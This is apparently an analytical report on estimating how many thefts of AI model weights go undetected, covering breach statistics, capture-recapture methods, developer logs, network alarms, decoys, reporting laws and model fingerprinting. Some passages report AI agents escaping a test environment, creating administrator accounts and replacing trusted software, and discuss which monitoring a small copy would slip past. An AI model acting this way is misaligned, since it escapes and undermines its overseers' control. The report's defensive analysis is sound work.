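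In 2024, victims themselves found only 43% of the intrusions. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes the increase as a sign that organisations can now see more of what happens on their networks. That is plausible, but the share would also rise if outsiders got worse at finding intrusions. Of every 100 intrusions that came to light in 2024, victims found 43, outsiders found 43 and attackers announced 14. If outsiders had found only 26 and nothing else had changed, the victims' share would have been 43 out of 83, or 52%.

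The same gap affects dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone detects it. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that Mandiant's median fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025. But an intrusion that nobody finds has no recorded dwell time, so it can't raise the median. If more than half of all intrusions were never found, the median for all of them would be infinite, however quickly people found the rest.

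The median time to detection was 122 days for espionage, and also for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. This is probably a better guide to the theft of model weights than the overall median, because people who steal weights also want to stay hidden. However, it covers only intruders who were caught. The overall median rose from 11 to 14 days in 2025, largely because Mandiant handled so many of these cases. Finding more well-hidden intruders can therefore make detection look slower.

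Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives hidden access to a network, stayed for 393 days on average, but companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, according to Mandiant. A company that can't show what the intruders took may have to assume the worst and disclose it. An AI developer in that position might report a theft of weights that never happened, so poor records can add false leaks to a count as well as hide real ones.

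### Breaches that never became public

Most American states require companies to tell customers when someone may have obtained their personal data. In a few states, the attorney general also publishes the companies' notification letters. Four such states accounted for about 40% of the publicly known breaches in 2014 but had only 14% of American firms. Many breaches in other states probably never became public, since companies in those four states are unlikely to have been so much worse at security.

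Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, used the differences between state laws to estimate how many. They took 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015, sorted them by state and by five sectors of the economy, and compared the number of breaches with the number of organisations. Three kinds of rule made a clear difference:

| Rule in the state's law | Effect on publicly known breaches |
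|---|---|
| The attorney general publishes notification letters | 43% more |
| Companies must also inform credit agencies | 34% more |
| Companies may stay silent if they judge harm unlikely | 21% fewer |

The model predicts that 1,264 breaches would have been made public in 2015, instead of 781, if every state had adopted the two disclosure rules and dropped the exemption. On that estimate, 483 breaches, or 38% of the predicted number, stayed hidden under existing laws.

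The method assumes that organisations in the same sector suffer breaches equally often in every state, so that differences in the counts come from the laws. It also handles multi-state companies poorly, because the database assigns each breach to the state where the company has its headquarters. Bisogni and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis without finance and general business, the sectors with the most multi-state companies. The effect of the exemption changed from 21% fewer breaches to about 2% more, which is indistinguishable from no effect, although they write that the direction of the effects stayed the same. The effect of publishing letters also became too uncertain to distinguish from chance, and only the effect of the credit-agency rule held up well. The part of the estimate that comes from the exemption is therefore weak.

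The predicted total could still be much too low. In the first three months of 2017, companies in the Netherlands reported 2,300 breaches to their regulator, more than the model predicts for the United States in a year. The Dutch rules cover different incidents, and Bisogni and colleagues suspect that companies there over-report because the regulator doesn't publish the notifications. Even so, the comparison suggests that the American total depends heavily on what companies have to report and to whom.

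Bisogni and colleagues could not estimate how many breaches companies never detected, but they found a clue in the notification letters. Retail and other general businesses had the lowest rate of known breaches, two to 12 times lower than other sectors. Hacking caused an unusually large share of those breaches, while only 29 were accidental disclosures, compared with the 51 expected from the pattern across all sectors. These businesses may have missed many of their own accidental disclosures. They may also have been less attractive targets, or had breaches too small to reach the news.

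In the letters, the time from breach to notification was also about five times as long for insider breaches as for accidental disclosures by the company. This matters for AI weights because an employee can copy a model without breaking in. Again, the letters cover only insiders who were eventually discovered.

### The Swiss estimate of more than 99%

*Estimating Dark Figures of Crime* (Bellert, Günster and Kozbur, 2026), a preliminary paper about companies in two Swiss cantons, gives a far higher estimate. Police recorded 1,285 cyber incidents in St Gallen from 2016 to 2023 and 360 in Zug from 2016 to 2024. Each canton had close to 40,000 registered companies, so in an average month 0.03% of companies in St Gallen and 0.01% in Zug reported an incident.

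An incident enters these records only if it happens and the company reports it. The data therefore contain only the product of two unknowns, as a count of leaks does. Bellert and colleagues try to separate the two by using characteristics that should affect only one of them. They assume, for example, that online shops suffer more crime but are no more likely to report it, and that limited companies report more because of stricter disclosure rules but are no more likely to be victims. A company's earlier reports can affect both. They ran the model once without company size and once with it:

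| Canton | Companies reporting an incident per month | Estimated victims per month, size left out | Estimated victims per month, size included |
|---|---|---|---|
| St Gallen | 0.03% | 17.9% | 10.8% |
| Zug | 0.01% | 9.8% | 2.4% |

In all four cases, more than 99.5% of incidents would be missing from police records. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because so few companies report anything that the hidden share stays above 99% even when the estimated victim rate varies several-fold. For Zug, the 95% interval for the victim rate is 7.0% to 17.2% when the model omits company size and 1.4% to 4.4% when size is included. The intervals don't overlap, so the choice of model matters more than the uncertainty within either interval.

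Bellert and colleagues also tested the assumptions and found evidence against them. A test value above 6.63 would be evidence that a characteristic affects both crime and reporting, and their values were between 31 and 145, so they advise caution. They predict reporting partly from whether a company has its registered office in another canton, as half of the reporting companies in St Gallen did. But a company from another canton appears in the data only if it reported an incident. The model can therefore overestimate how likely outside companies are to report, because the data leave out those that reported nothing.

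The method closely recovered the true rates in simulated data. But about 60% of the simulated subjects had a recorded crime, roughly 2,000 times the share in St Gallen. Brennan and colleagues found in their own simulations that this kind of separation can fail badly even when the assumptions are correct.

The estimates are also hard to believe for serious attacks. A monthly rate of 17.9% means the average company in St Gallen is a victim in about two months of every year, and most companies there have a single employee. That might be true if every minor online fraud is counted. Police records probably miss the great majority of such incidents, but the 99% figure is too uncertain to use for estimating detection probabilities for anything else.

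### Estimating a total from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on none of them. Biologists developed it to count animals. Suppose someone catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she catches 50 fish and finds marks on ten. A fifth of the second catch was marked, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake, for a total of about 500.

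With two lists of incidents, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers on each list and *m* is the number on both. The estimated total is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

As with the fish, the share of the second list that also appears on the first, *m*/*n*₂, estimates the share of all incidents that appear on the first, *n*₁/*N*.

The formula works only if several conditions hold. Each entry must be a real incident, and the analyst must recognise when two entries describe the same one. The population must be closed, meaning every incident could have reached both lists during the period. Being on one list must not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other.

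That last condition, independence, often fails. Suppose there are 100 incidents, 50 on one list and 40 on the other. If the lists are independent, about 20 incidents should be on both, and the formula gives 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. If the same serious incidents tend to reach both lists, the overlap might be 30, and the estimate falls to 67. If reaching one list makes an incident less likely to reach the other, the overlap might be 10, and the estimate rises to 200.

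Analysts can weaken the independence condition by comparing similar incidents. For example, large companies might be more likely than small ones to appear on both lists, while the lists are independent among companies of the same size. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for such estimates, explains that some assumption of this kind is necessary to identify the total from two lists. Better data about the known cases can't fully replace that assumption. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies the method to deaths in the Gaza conflict, points out that people on no list are by definition outside the sample.

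### Ransomware against large Dutch companies

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) applied capture-recapture to ransomware in the Netherlands from 2019 to 2022. It compared police reports, the records of a leading incident response firm, which helps victims recover, and leak sites, where ransomware gangs expose victims who haven't paid. For companies with more than 250 employees, the police had 48 attacks, the response firm 11 and the leak sites 19. Some attacks were on more than one list, so the three lists together had 57 different attacks.

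Applying the two-list formula to each pair gives quite different totals:

| Lists compared | Attacks on each list | Attacks on both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and leak sites | 48 and 19 | 10 | 91 |
| Response firm and leak sites | 11 and 19 | 3 | 70 |
| Police and response firm | 48 and 11 | 10 | 53 |

The estimate of 53 must be too low, because the three lists together contain 57 attacks. It comes from a very large overlap, as the police knew about ten of the response firm's 11 cases. The firm may have encouraged its clients to go to the police, or the worst attacks may have led companies to contact both the firm and the police, and either would break the independence condition.

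The estimate of 91 could also be too low. A company that pays quickly and wants no publicity is likely to stay off the leak sites and avoid the police. Such companies would be missing from both lists more often than chance predicts, and the formula would not account for that.

With a third list, an analyst can allow for some of these connections. A simple version leaves out the 11 attacks that the response firm handled. The leak sites listed 16 others, and the police knew about eight of them, or half. If the police also knew about half of the attacks that never reached a leak site or the response firm, then the 30 attacks known only to the police imply another 30 that nobody recorded. Adding those to the 57 recorded attacks gives a total of 87.

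The model that Meurs and colleagues prefer also uses data from attacks on smaller companies, and it produces a figure of 80.7 for large companies. They treat this as the number of unseen attacks and add the 57 known ones to get their published total of 138.

The figure of 138 seems to count the 57 known attacks twice. The table comparing different models lists totals, not unseen attacks. For the version worked out above, it shows 87, which is 57 known attacks plus 30 unseen ones. For medium-sized companies, the same calculation gives 88 known and 28 unseen attacks, and the table shows 116. Fitting the preferred model to the published counts gives about 24 unseen attacks on large companies, so the model's actual estimate of the total appears to be about 81.

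The correction lowers the share of attacks missing from all three lists from 59% to about 29%. With the corrected total of 81 attacks, about 71% were on at least one list, and the police knew about 59%. The paper's abstract gives 41.4% as the share of attacks on large companies that were "reported to the police", but that is the share on at least one list (57 of the original total of 138). The police had 48 attacks, or 35% of that original total.

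Even the corrected figure is uncertain. The 95% interval for the total extends to about 123 attacks, which would put the hidden share at 54%. Other models in the paper give totals between 72 and 169. The model with 81 attacks is best on one standard score that weighs fit against complexity, while the model with 169 is narrowly best on another. Meurs and colleagues reject the larger estimate partly because that model also implies nearly 12,000 attacks on small companies, which they consider unrealistic.

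A survey by the Dutch statistics office suggests that more attacks were missing than the model estimated. In it, 4.0% of large companies reported a ransomware attack in 2021 and 2.3% did in 2022. The paper's figures imply that there were about 2,600 large companies, which would mean roughly 160 attacks in two years, twice the model's corrected estimate for four years. Meurs and colleagues say the two sources agree, but they compare the survey's yearly rates with an interval of 2.1% to 4.7% that covers the whole four-year period.

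The survey's estimate may be too high because it may include failed attacks and companies affected through someone else's systems. The survey may also have reached victims who didn't tell the police or a response firm and never appeared on a leak site. If those victims differed systematically from the ones on the lists, the overlap between the lists would provide little information about them.

### Assumptions that the lists can't test

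Comparing models can't settle how many cases are missing from every list, because two models can match the known cases equally well and still give totals that differ by any amount. Each estimate therefore needs an assumption about how the missing cases relate to the known ones, as Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*. They argue that an analyst who can't justify such an assumption for a particular set of lists should not produce an estimate.

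With three lists, a common assumption is that the connection between any two of them is equally strong whether or not a case is on the third. This allows every pair of lists to depend on each other and gives a simple formula:

Hidden cases = (cases on all three × only on A × only on B × only on C) / (only on A and B × only on A and C × only on B and C)

For large Dutch companies alone, the formula gives 2 × 30 × 0 × 8 / (8 × 8 × 1) = 0 hidden attacks. The estimate is zero because every case on the response firm's list was also on at least one of the other two. One case found only on the firm's list would have raised the estimate to 7.5. For medium-sized companies, the formula gives no answer because one of the overlaps is zero, which would mean dividing by zero. The lists contain 57 attacks on large companies and 88 on medium-sized ones, far more than any list of known weight leaks.

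Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues also explain that analysts often choose simpler models, which assume that some pairs of lists are independent, because they give more stable estimates. Those estimates can be badly wrong if the assumption is false. The preferred Dutch model assumes that the police and leak-site lists are independent after accounting for company size and the response firm's involvement. A company that pays to avoid publicity would violate this assumption.

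### Why silent copies can be on no list

A ransomware victim almost always knows about the attack, because the files stop opening and a demand for money arrives. So somebody knew about most of the hidden attacks in the Dutch study. They were missing from the records because the victim didn't tell the police or use that particular response firm, and the gang didn't post the victim's name. When a model is silently copied, its owner may not know there is anything to report. In the months before WikiLeaks published the CIA's stolen hacking tools, the CIA itself didn't know about the theft.

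Suppose there have been 20 thefts of model weights. In ten cases the thief posted the file, and in the other ten the thief kept it private and left no trace. One list has eight of the public cases and another has five, with four on both. The formula gives 8 × 5 / 4 = 10, which is the number of public leaks but only half the total number of thefts. More lists of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still exclude the private thefts.

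An estimator by the statistician Anne Chao is useful when some cases are harder to find than others. It uses the number of different cases seen, *n*, the number seen exactly once, *f*₁, and the number seen exactly twice, *f*₂. *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) gives the formula as:

*N* = *n* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

If many cases have turned up only once, others have probably not turned up at all. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Complexity from Competition Experiments between Two Populations* (2013) illustrates this with a birdwatcher who catches 50 birds of 15 species, four of which appear only once. If two species appear twice, Chao's formula gives 15 + 4² / (2 × 2) = 19 species. This is only a lower estimate, because the forest might contain many species so rare that the birdwatcher would almost certainly miss them.

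The mathematics shows why. Assume that the number of times a case turns up follows the Poisson model used earlier for leaks, with an average of μ that can differ between cases. Writing E for the average over all *N* cases, the expected numbers seen never, once and twice are:

- *f*₀ = *N* × E[e^(−μ)]
- *f*₁ = *N* × E[μe^(−μ)]
- *f*₂ = *N* × E[μ²e^(−μ)] / 2

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives *f*₁² ≤ 2*f*₀*f*₂, so the number of cases never seen, *f*₀, is at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). *f*₀ equals this lower bound only if every case has the same μ. A case with no chance of turning up has a μ of zero. It adds one to *f*₀ but nothing to *f*₁ or *f*₂, so it doesn't change the lower bound.

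If 50 leaks each turn up once on average and another 50 can't turn up at all, we would expect to see about 32 different leaks, 18 of them once and nine twice. Chao's formula adds about 18 unseen leaks and gives a total of 50, although there were 100. The estimate would still be 50 if there were 5,000 undetectable leaks.

Better versions of the formula exist, but they need much more data. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) notes that Chao's estimate can be far too low when cases differ greatly, and improves on it by also using cases seen more than twice. The improved version is designed for samples of up to millions or billions of observations, and it still can't detect cases that have no chance of appearing.

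For Chao's formula to give a lower bound, the entries must also be real. A criminal's false claim to have stolen a model would probably appear on only one list and so add to *f*₁. With four leaks seen once and two seen twice, the formula adds four hidden leaks. Two false claims would raise *f*₁ to six and the estimate of hidden leaks from four to nine.

The known leaks of AI weights are too few for any of these methods. Suppose one list comes from news reports and another from security researchers, and both contain only LLaMA and miqu. The two-list formula gives 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 leaks in total, so none appear to be hidden. Chao's formula also adds none, because neither leak was seen only once. But both lists would draw on the same public posts, so their agreement is no evidence that other leaks are rare.

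With such short lists, a single match can also change the estimate a lot. If each list had two leaks and one leak appeared on both, the estimate would be four leaks in total. If no leak appeared on both, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate. It can also be hard to decide what counts as a match, because two identical copies of a model may come from one theft or two.

Two lists would be more useful if they found leaks in separate ways. One could come from developers' records of who copied files, and the other from outside searches for models in circulation. But outsiders can't normally see developers' records, and a copy that stays private could appear only in those records.

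## What can a developer's own records show about a copied model?

If a thief copies a model and uses it in private, the developer's own records may contain the only trace of the theft. Useful records include logs of who opened the files, measurements of network traffic, an inventory of checkpoints, alarms on decoy files and records of encryption keys. The developer has to set all of these up before the theft, and none of them covers every way a copy can leave.

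### Access logs

An access log records which account opened a file and when. RAND defines five levels of security for model weights, and the first, which would stop only amateurs, includes such a log. After a theft, investigators can check the accounts listed in the log.

Theft is hard to spot in an access log because nearly all the entries record legitimate use. If 50 people and programs each read a model ten times a day, a year's log has about 180,000 entries. An authorised employee who reads the file once more to take it home adds one entry that looks like the rest, because the log doesn't show what happens to the file afterwards.

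A log also shows which account was used, but not necessarily who used it. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in the summer of 2026, many research jobs shared one login for an internal store of software packages, so a record of that login alone couldn't identify the agent behind it. Agents also gave themselves administrator rights, and staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The store held software rather than model weights, but a log of checkpoint access would have the same problem if an intruder used an employee's password.

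One remedy is to make innocent log entries rarer. At RAND's third security level, which also covers disgruntled employees, staff use the weights only through software that makes the file hard to copy. Anyone who reads the file directly then stands out in the logs. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Such a limit may be especially awkward for research on deliberately misaligned models, because looking for a hidden trait often means examining the weights themselves.

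### Network volume

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte (8 bits) each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it takes about two hours and 13 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. At either speed, an alert that staff read the next morning would come too late to stop the copying but would still reveal it.

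Whether an extra terabyte stands out depends on the ordinary traffic. Suppose a group of research computers sends out an average of 10 terabytes a day, and the daily total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 terabytes. An alarm set to go off above 10.9 terabytes would be triggered by ordinary traffic about once every two years. The table shows how the alarm performs if the whole model is sent out in one day, and how long the transfer would take if hardware limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second. The size of the adapter, a small set of extra weights for an existing model, is an assumption.

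| Model | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second | Chance of an alarm that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, 8 bits each | 1 terabyte | 2 hours 13 minutes | 9 days | 63% |
| 70 billion weights, 16 bits each | 140 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 0.6% |
| Adapter for a public model | 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | 13 minutes | 0.1% |

The alarm will probably detect the copying of the largest model. On a day when someone copies the adapter, it is no more likely to go off than on any other day. An alarm sensitive enough to detect the adapter half the time would also go off on about half of all ordinary days.

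Developers can do better than this by monitoring individual machines. If a server that stores checkpoints normally sends nothing outside the company, even one gigabyte leaving it is suspicious. But this works only if researchers keep their models on such servers, not on machines that exchange data with the internet all day.

RAND recommends hardware limits on outgoing traffic starting at its fourth security level, which is meant to protect against most operations by leading state hackers. Some of its experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously hinder legitimate work. For small models, the sceptics have the better case. A limit of ten megabits per second would give staff nine days to notice the trillion-weight model being copied out. Delaying the adapter as long would require a limit of about ten kilobits per second, slower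 than an old dial-up modem.

OpenAI says the approved network connections of its research computers now have systems to detect unusual traffic volumes and exfiltration. It hasn't published the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether an adapter would trigger them. A copy that leaves on a portable drive doesn't show up in network traffic, so detecting it requires a separate record of the devices people connect. A developer also can't see the traffic of a partner that already holds a copy, such as the Mistral customer whose employee leaked miqu.

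### An inventory of checkpoints

Nothing goes missing from an inventory of checkpoints when someone steals a copy, but the inventory shows the developer which machines need logs and alarms. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, calls for a secure registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. It also calls for alerts when someone copies weights to a device the developer doesn't manage, and for a check, at least every six months, of who may access the weights.

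A developer can find a stray copy inside the company, such as a checkpoint on a researcher's laptop, by comparing the registry with what is on its machines. RAND warns that one poorly guarded extra copy is enough for a thief, however well the developer protects the rest. Keeping the registry complete is hard. OpenAI, for example, found another checkpoint six days after it thought it had shut down the whole family.

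The registry should also list copies held by partners, with the recipient's name and the date. The entry won't show whether the partner passed the model on, but it narrows down the possible sources if a copy turns up. For each checkpoint, the developer can also record a checksum, a short code calculated from the file. A file found online with the same checksum is almost certainly an exact copy.

Research models are harder to keep records of because there can be so many of them. *AuditBench* has 56 variants, and saving ten checkpoints of each would have created 560 entries to keep up to date. Security staff may also pay less attention to these models. RAND's recommendations focus on research with large trained models and leave out work on smaller ones.

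### Decoy files

A decoy, which security specialists call a honeypot, is a file that looks like a valuable checkpoint but that nobody needs for their work. A single opening therefore justifies an investigation, whereas one more reading of a real checkpoint means little. RAND recommends decoys starting at its third level. OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems.

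Decoys work equally well for small and large models, which makes them attractive for research projects. The decoy has to look real, few employees should know about it, and somebody has to respond to the alarm. A decoy is most useful against an intruder who doesn't know the network. If the intruder opens one file at random from nine real checkpoints and one decoy, the chance of an alarm is 10%, and if the intruder opens all ten, it is close to 100%. An employee who copies the model she works on every day, or a partner who already has the file, has no reason to open the decoy.

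### Encryption keys

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. From its second security level up, RAND recommends keeping every key in a key management system, which can record each request for a key. These records help show whether the thief can use the copy, which access logs don't show. If someone copied an encrypted checkpoint and every key request has an innocent explanation, the thief probably has a file that won't run.

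But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, so ordinary work also produces key requests, and a person who is allowed to run the model may be able to get the decrypted weights without making an unusual one. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the next step should be confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. In 2024 RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. The European Commission's chapter now calls for it "as appropriate".

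Key records also don't cover copies that nobody encrypted, which could easily include an adapter on a shared research drive. If a developer changes the keys after an incident, as OpenAI began to do with the checkpoints involved in July, the old key will still open an old copy.

### "No evidence of copying" and evidence of no copying

After a break-in, companies often announce that they found no evidence that anyone took their data. This may be because nobody did, or because the records could not have shown it. OpenAI's technical report includes a similar statement about tampering. Agents replaced a trusted piece of software in an internal store with their own version, and OpenAI "found no evidence" that any other job had downloaded or run the replacement. This is reassuring if the store recorded every download, but OpenAI doesn't say in the report whether it did.

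How much an empty search should reassure anyone can be calculated. Let *t* be the chance, before the search, that someone copied the weights, and *d* the chance that the search would find a copying that had happened. If the search finds nothing, the chance that someone copied the weights becomes:

*t*(1 − *d*) / (*t*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *t*)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone copied a company's model during the past year. The company's logs cover 80% of the routes by which a copy could leave, and it keeps them for 90 days, about 25% of the year. An investigator who sees the relevant entry recognises it 70% of the time. The chance of detecting a copy, *d*, is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.14, and finding nothing lowers the chance that the model was copied only from 5% to 4.3%. Suppose a second company's logs cover 95% of the routes and go back the whole year, and its investigator recognises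 the entry 90% of the time. Then *d* is about 0.86, and finding nothing lowers the chance from 5% to 0.8%. Both companies could truthfully announce that they found no evidence of copying, but only the second would have good evidence that no copying took place.

To get a value of *d* that high, a developer needs a complete inventory of copies, including backups, and records of every route by which a copy could leave, including portable drives. It also has to keep the logs where the people and programs being logged can't change them. Joshua Schulte, for example, deleted hundreds of log files after copying the CIA's hacking tools. RAND recommends protecting logs in hardware at its fourth security level. The 70% and 90% in the example are the hardest numbers to know, and a developer can estimate them only by staging harmless thefts and checking whether anyone notices.

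Logs should also go back to the day the developer saved the checkpoint, since a theft could have happened at any time after that. The CIA learned of its loss after almost a year, so logs kept for only 90 days would not have covered the theft. The European Commission's chapter says relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident. It requires companies to keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years, but it doesn't set a period for routine access logs. Saving storage is a weak reason to delete them early, since a million entries a day at 500 bytes each add up to about 180 gigabytes a year, not much more than one copy of Llama 3.3 70B.

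OpenAI says it is introducing a common standard of monitoring across its research systems, covering accounts, networks and the software that controls its computers. It is also installing sensors on individual machines to detect unusual activity. These sensible steps should raise *d*. But the company's published plan doesn't mention an inventory of checkpoints or how long it will keep logs, so outsiders would still find it hard to judge a future statement that it had found no evidence of theft.

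### What developers have to report

A developer that discovers a theft may have to tell a government, depending on where it operates and what happened next. The EU's code of practice is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models the Commission could enforce from August 2026. California's rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's are in the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and whose current wording is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

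| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Signed in September 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | The most advanced general-purpose models, presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if someone develops, deploys or operates them in New York |
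| Thefts to report | Serious security breaches, including exfiltration of weights | Thefts of weights that result in death or bodily injury | Thefts of weights that result in death or bodily injury |
| Deadline | Five days after becoming aware | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after establishing the incident or having good reason to believe it occurred |

Because of the condition about death or injury, neither state law would normally require a developer to report that a foreign government had stolen a model and used it quietly for research, even if the developer had video of the thief. If someone did die, the developer would have to connect the death to the stolen copy before the requirement applied. Both laws have another category that doesn't require an injury, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.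 That category could cover a model that secretly copied itself, but not copying by a person.

The EU code has no such condition, and it applies even when the developer has only a reasonable suspicion. But it defines exfiltration as access or transfer by the model itself or by "an unauthorised actor". It isn't clear whether this covers someone who is allowed to have the files and passes them on, which is apparently how LLaMA and miqu leaked.

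Most small research models fall outside all three sets of rules. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. Training in a hidden trait adds very little to that total. California encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold.

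California and New York both count the computing power used for the original training as well as for later fine-tuning, so a deliberately misaligned version of a company's most advanced model is above the threshold if the original is. The company would have to report the theft of that version, but only if it led to death or injury. An outside researcher who fine-tunes somebody else's model would not normally have this duty, because it falls on those who used enough computing power themselves to pass the threshold. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that California's law has no such exemption.

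The EU's AI Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, which could exclude many of these models. The code also lifts its security requirements, but not its reporting duty, for any model less capable than one that anybody can download. This second exemption depends only on what a model can do, so a model trained to deceive its users would get the same exemption as a harmless one.

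Even when a developer reports a theft, the public may not hear of it, because both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. From 2028, New York will produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the figures will be anonymised and combined.

All the deadlines start only once the developer knows of the incident or has reason to suspect it, so a developer whose logs are too poor to reveal a theft could comply with every reporting rule without ever filing a report. The EU code calls for measures that help developers notice a theft, such as the registry and the copying alerts. The two states require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights, but they don't specify what records to keep.

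## Can watermarks and fingerprints identify a stolen model?

Watermarks and fingerprints can often identify a stolen model, but only if someone can examine the file or query the model. A watermark is always planted on purpose by the developer, while a fingerprint is any distinctive pattern in a model's weights or answers, whether natural or trained in. A checksum can identify an exact copy, but it changes if even one weight does. People who obtain a model often modify it by fine-tuning it, quantising it or merging it with another model by averaging their weights. A good test still identifies the model after such changes and rarely flags an unrelated one.

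The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) sorts fingerprints partly by whether a tester needs the model file or only the model's answers.

| Method | What the tester needs | When the developer has to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | The file | Can wait until after the theft |
| Natural patterns in answers | Answers | Can wait until after the theft |
| Secret questions and answers trained into the model | Answers | Before the theft |
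| A different mark for each recipient | Answers | Before sending out each copy |

### Comparing the weights

A model's numbers are random at first, and training then changes them. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that each random starting point leaves its own fingerprint, which was still recognisable at every later checkpoint the researchers tested.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that calculates how likely two models would be to look as similar as they do if they had started from separate random weights. The researchers simulate alternative versions of each model that would have been equally likely under their assumptions about training. If the real models resemble each other more than nearly all the simulated versions do, they probably share an origin. The test found every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 openly available models.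 A second version still works after deliberate changes to the weights, but its probabilities are no longer exact.

In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) describe another weight fingerprint, which they say survives fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning (removing less important weights). They also warn that some existing methods have high false positive rates.

Many deliberately misaligned research models are built on public models, so a shared origin is weak evidence of theft. A fingerprint test will match a variant of Llama 3.3 70B to every other model built on Llama 3.3 70B, and nearly all of those are legitimate. A developer that has the suspect model's file can subtract the public Llama weights from both models and compare what remains, but a tester who sees only the model's answers can't.

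### Natural patterns in a model's answers

If a thief offers a stolen model as an online service, outsiders can send it prompts but can't see the file. Even trivial prompts can help identify the model, because language models are bad at choosing at random. When someone asks for a random number between 1 and 100, a model tends to give the same few numbers, and those numbers differ from model to model.

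Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, put ten requests of this kind to 165 models in four languages, for about $0.21 per model. The aim was to help customers check whether a service runs the model it advertises. The test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one setting it wrongly rejects that share of genuine models and wrongly accepts the same share of impostors. That may be good enough to check one supplier, but a search through a million unrelated models would produce about 73,000 false alarms.

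Bruckner also found a company's flagship model whose answers were indistinguishable from those of an open model in Alibaba's Qwen family. Even if the company built its product on Qwen, that was not a leak, because Alibaba had published the model. The same model can also look different on different services. In 10 of 34 comparisons between services that claimed to run the same model, the answers differed enough to fail the test.

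Testers can reduce false alarms by comparing the suspect with controls, which are similar models known to be unrelated to it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often the suspect and the original give the same next word, then checks whether the controls agree with the suspect significantly less often. If the original writes computer code in French, the controls should ideally do the same. Otherwise the suspect may match the original more often than the controls do only because both have that speciality.

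*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead uses the order of the original model's training data. The resulting tests give exact probabilities and need no planted mark, but they require either a great deal of text from the suspect or retraining several models.

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify copies of a model using questions that the model answers oddly. The method starts with a multiple-choice question and the model's answer, say B. A program then searches for extra text that makes the model switch to an answer to which it had given a very low probability, say D. Copies of the model tend to make the same switch, while unrelated models do so less often. The method doesn't change the model, so a developer can prepare the questions after a theft.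 Finding each question takes about 20 minutes of computing, so a set of 20 takes nearly seven hours.

They tested four original models with between 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights. The suspect models included versions that other people had fine-tuned or pruned. The average AUC was 0.986, which means a randomly chosen descendant had a 98.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. But unrelated models still gave the chosen answer to between 10% and 31% of the questions on average, compared with 43% to 68% for descendants. For Llama 3 8B, descendants matched on about nine questions out of 20 and unrelated models on about six.

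The experiment was also too small to measure a low false positive rate, because it compared each original with only 8 to 11 unrelated models. Even if a test flags none of nine unrelated models, its false positive rate could be as high as 28% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

Wu and colleagues then questioned a Llama 3 model through a commercial service. The original gave the chosen answer only 29% of the time, and three unrelated models gave it 0% to 12% of the time. Merging the model with another did not weaken the results in their tests, but they used only a close relative, which made the test fairly easy.

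They also trained a different model on 2,472 of the original's answers, and its AUC rose from 0.31 to 0.88. This is useful for catching imitators, but it means that a match can come from distillation, without any leak of the weights file.

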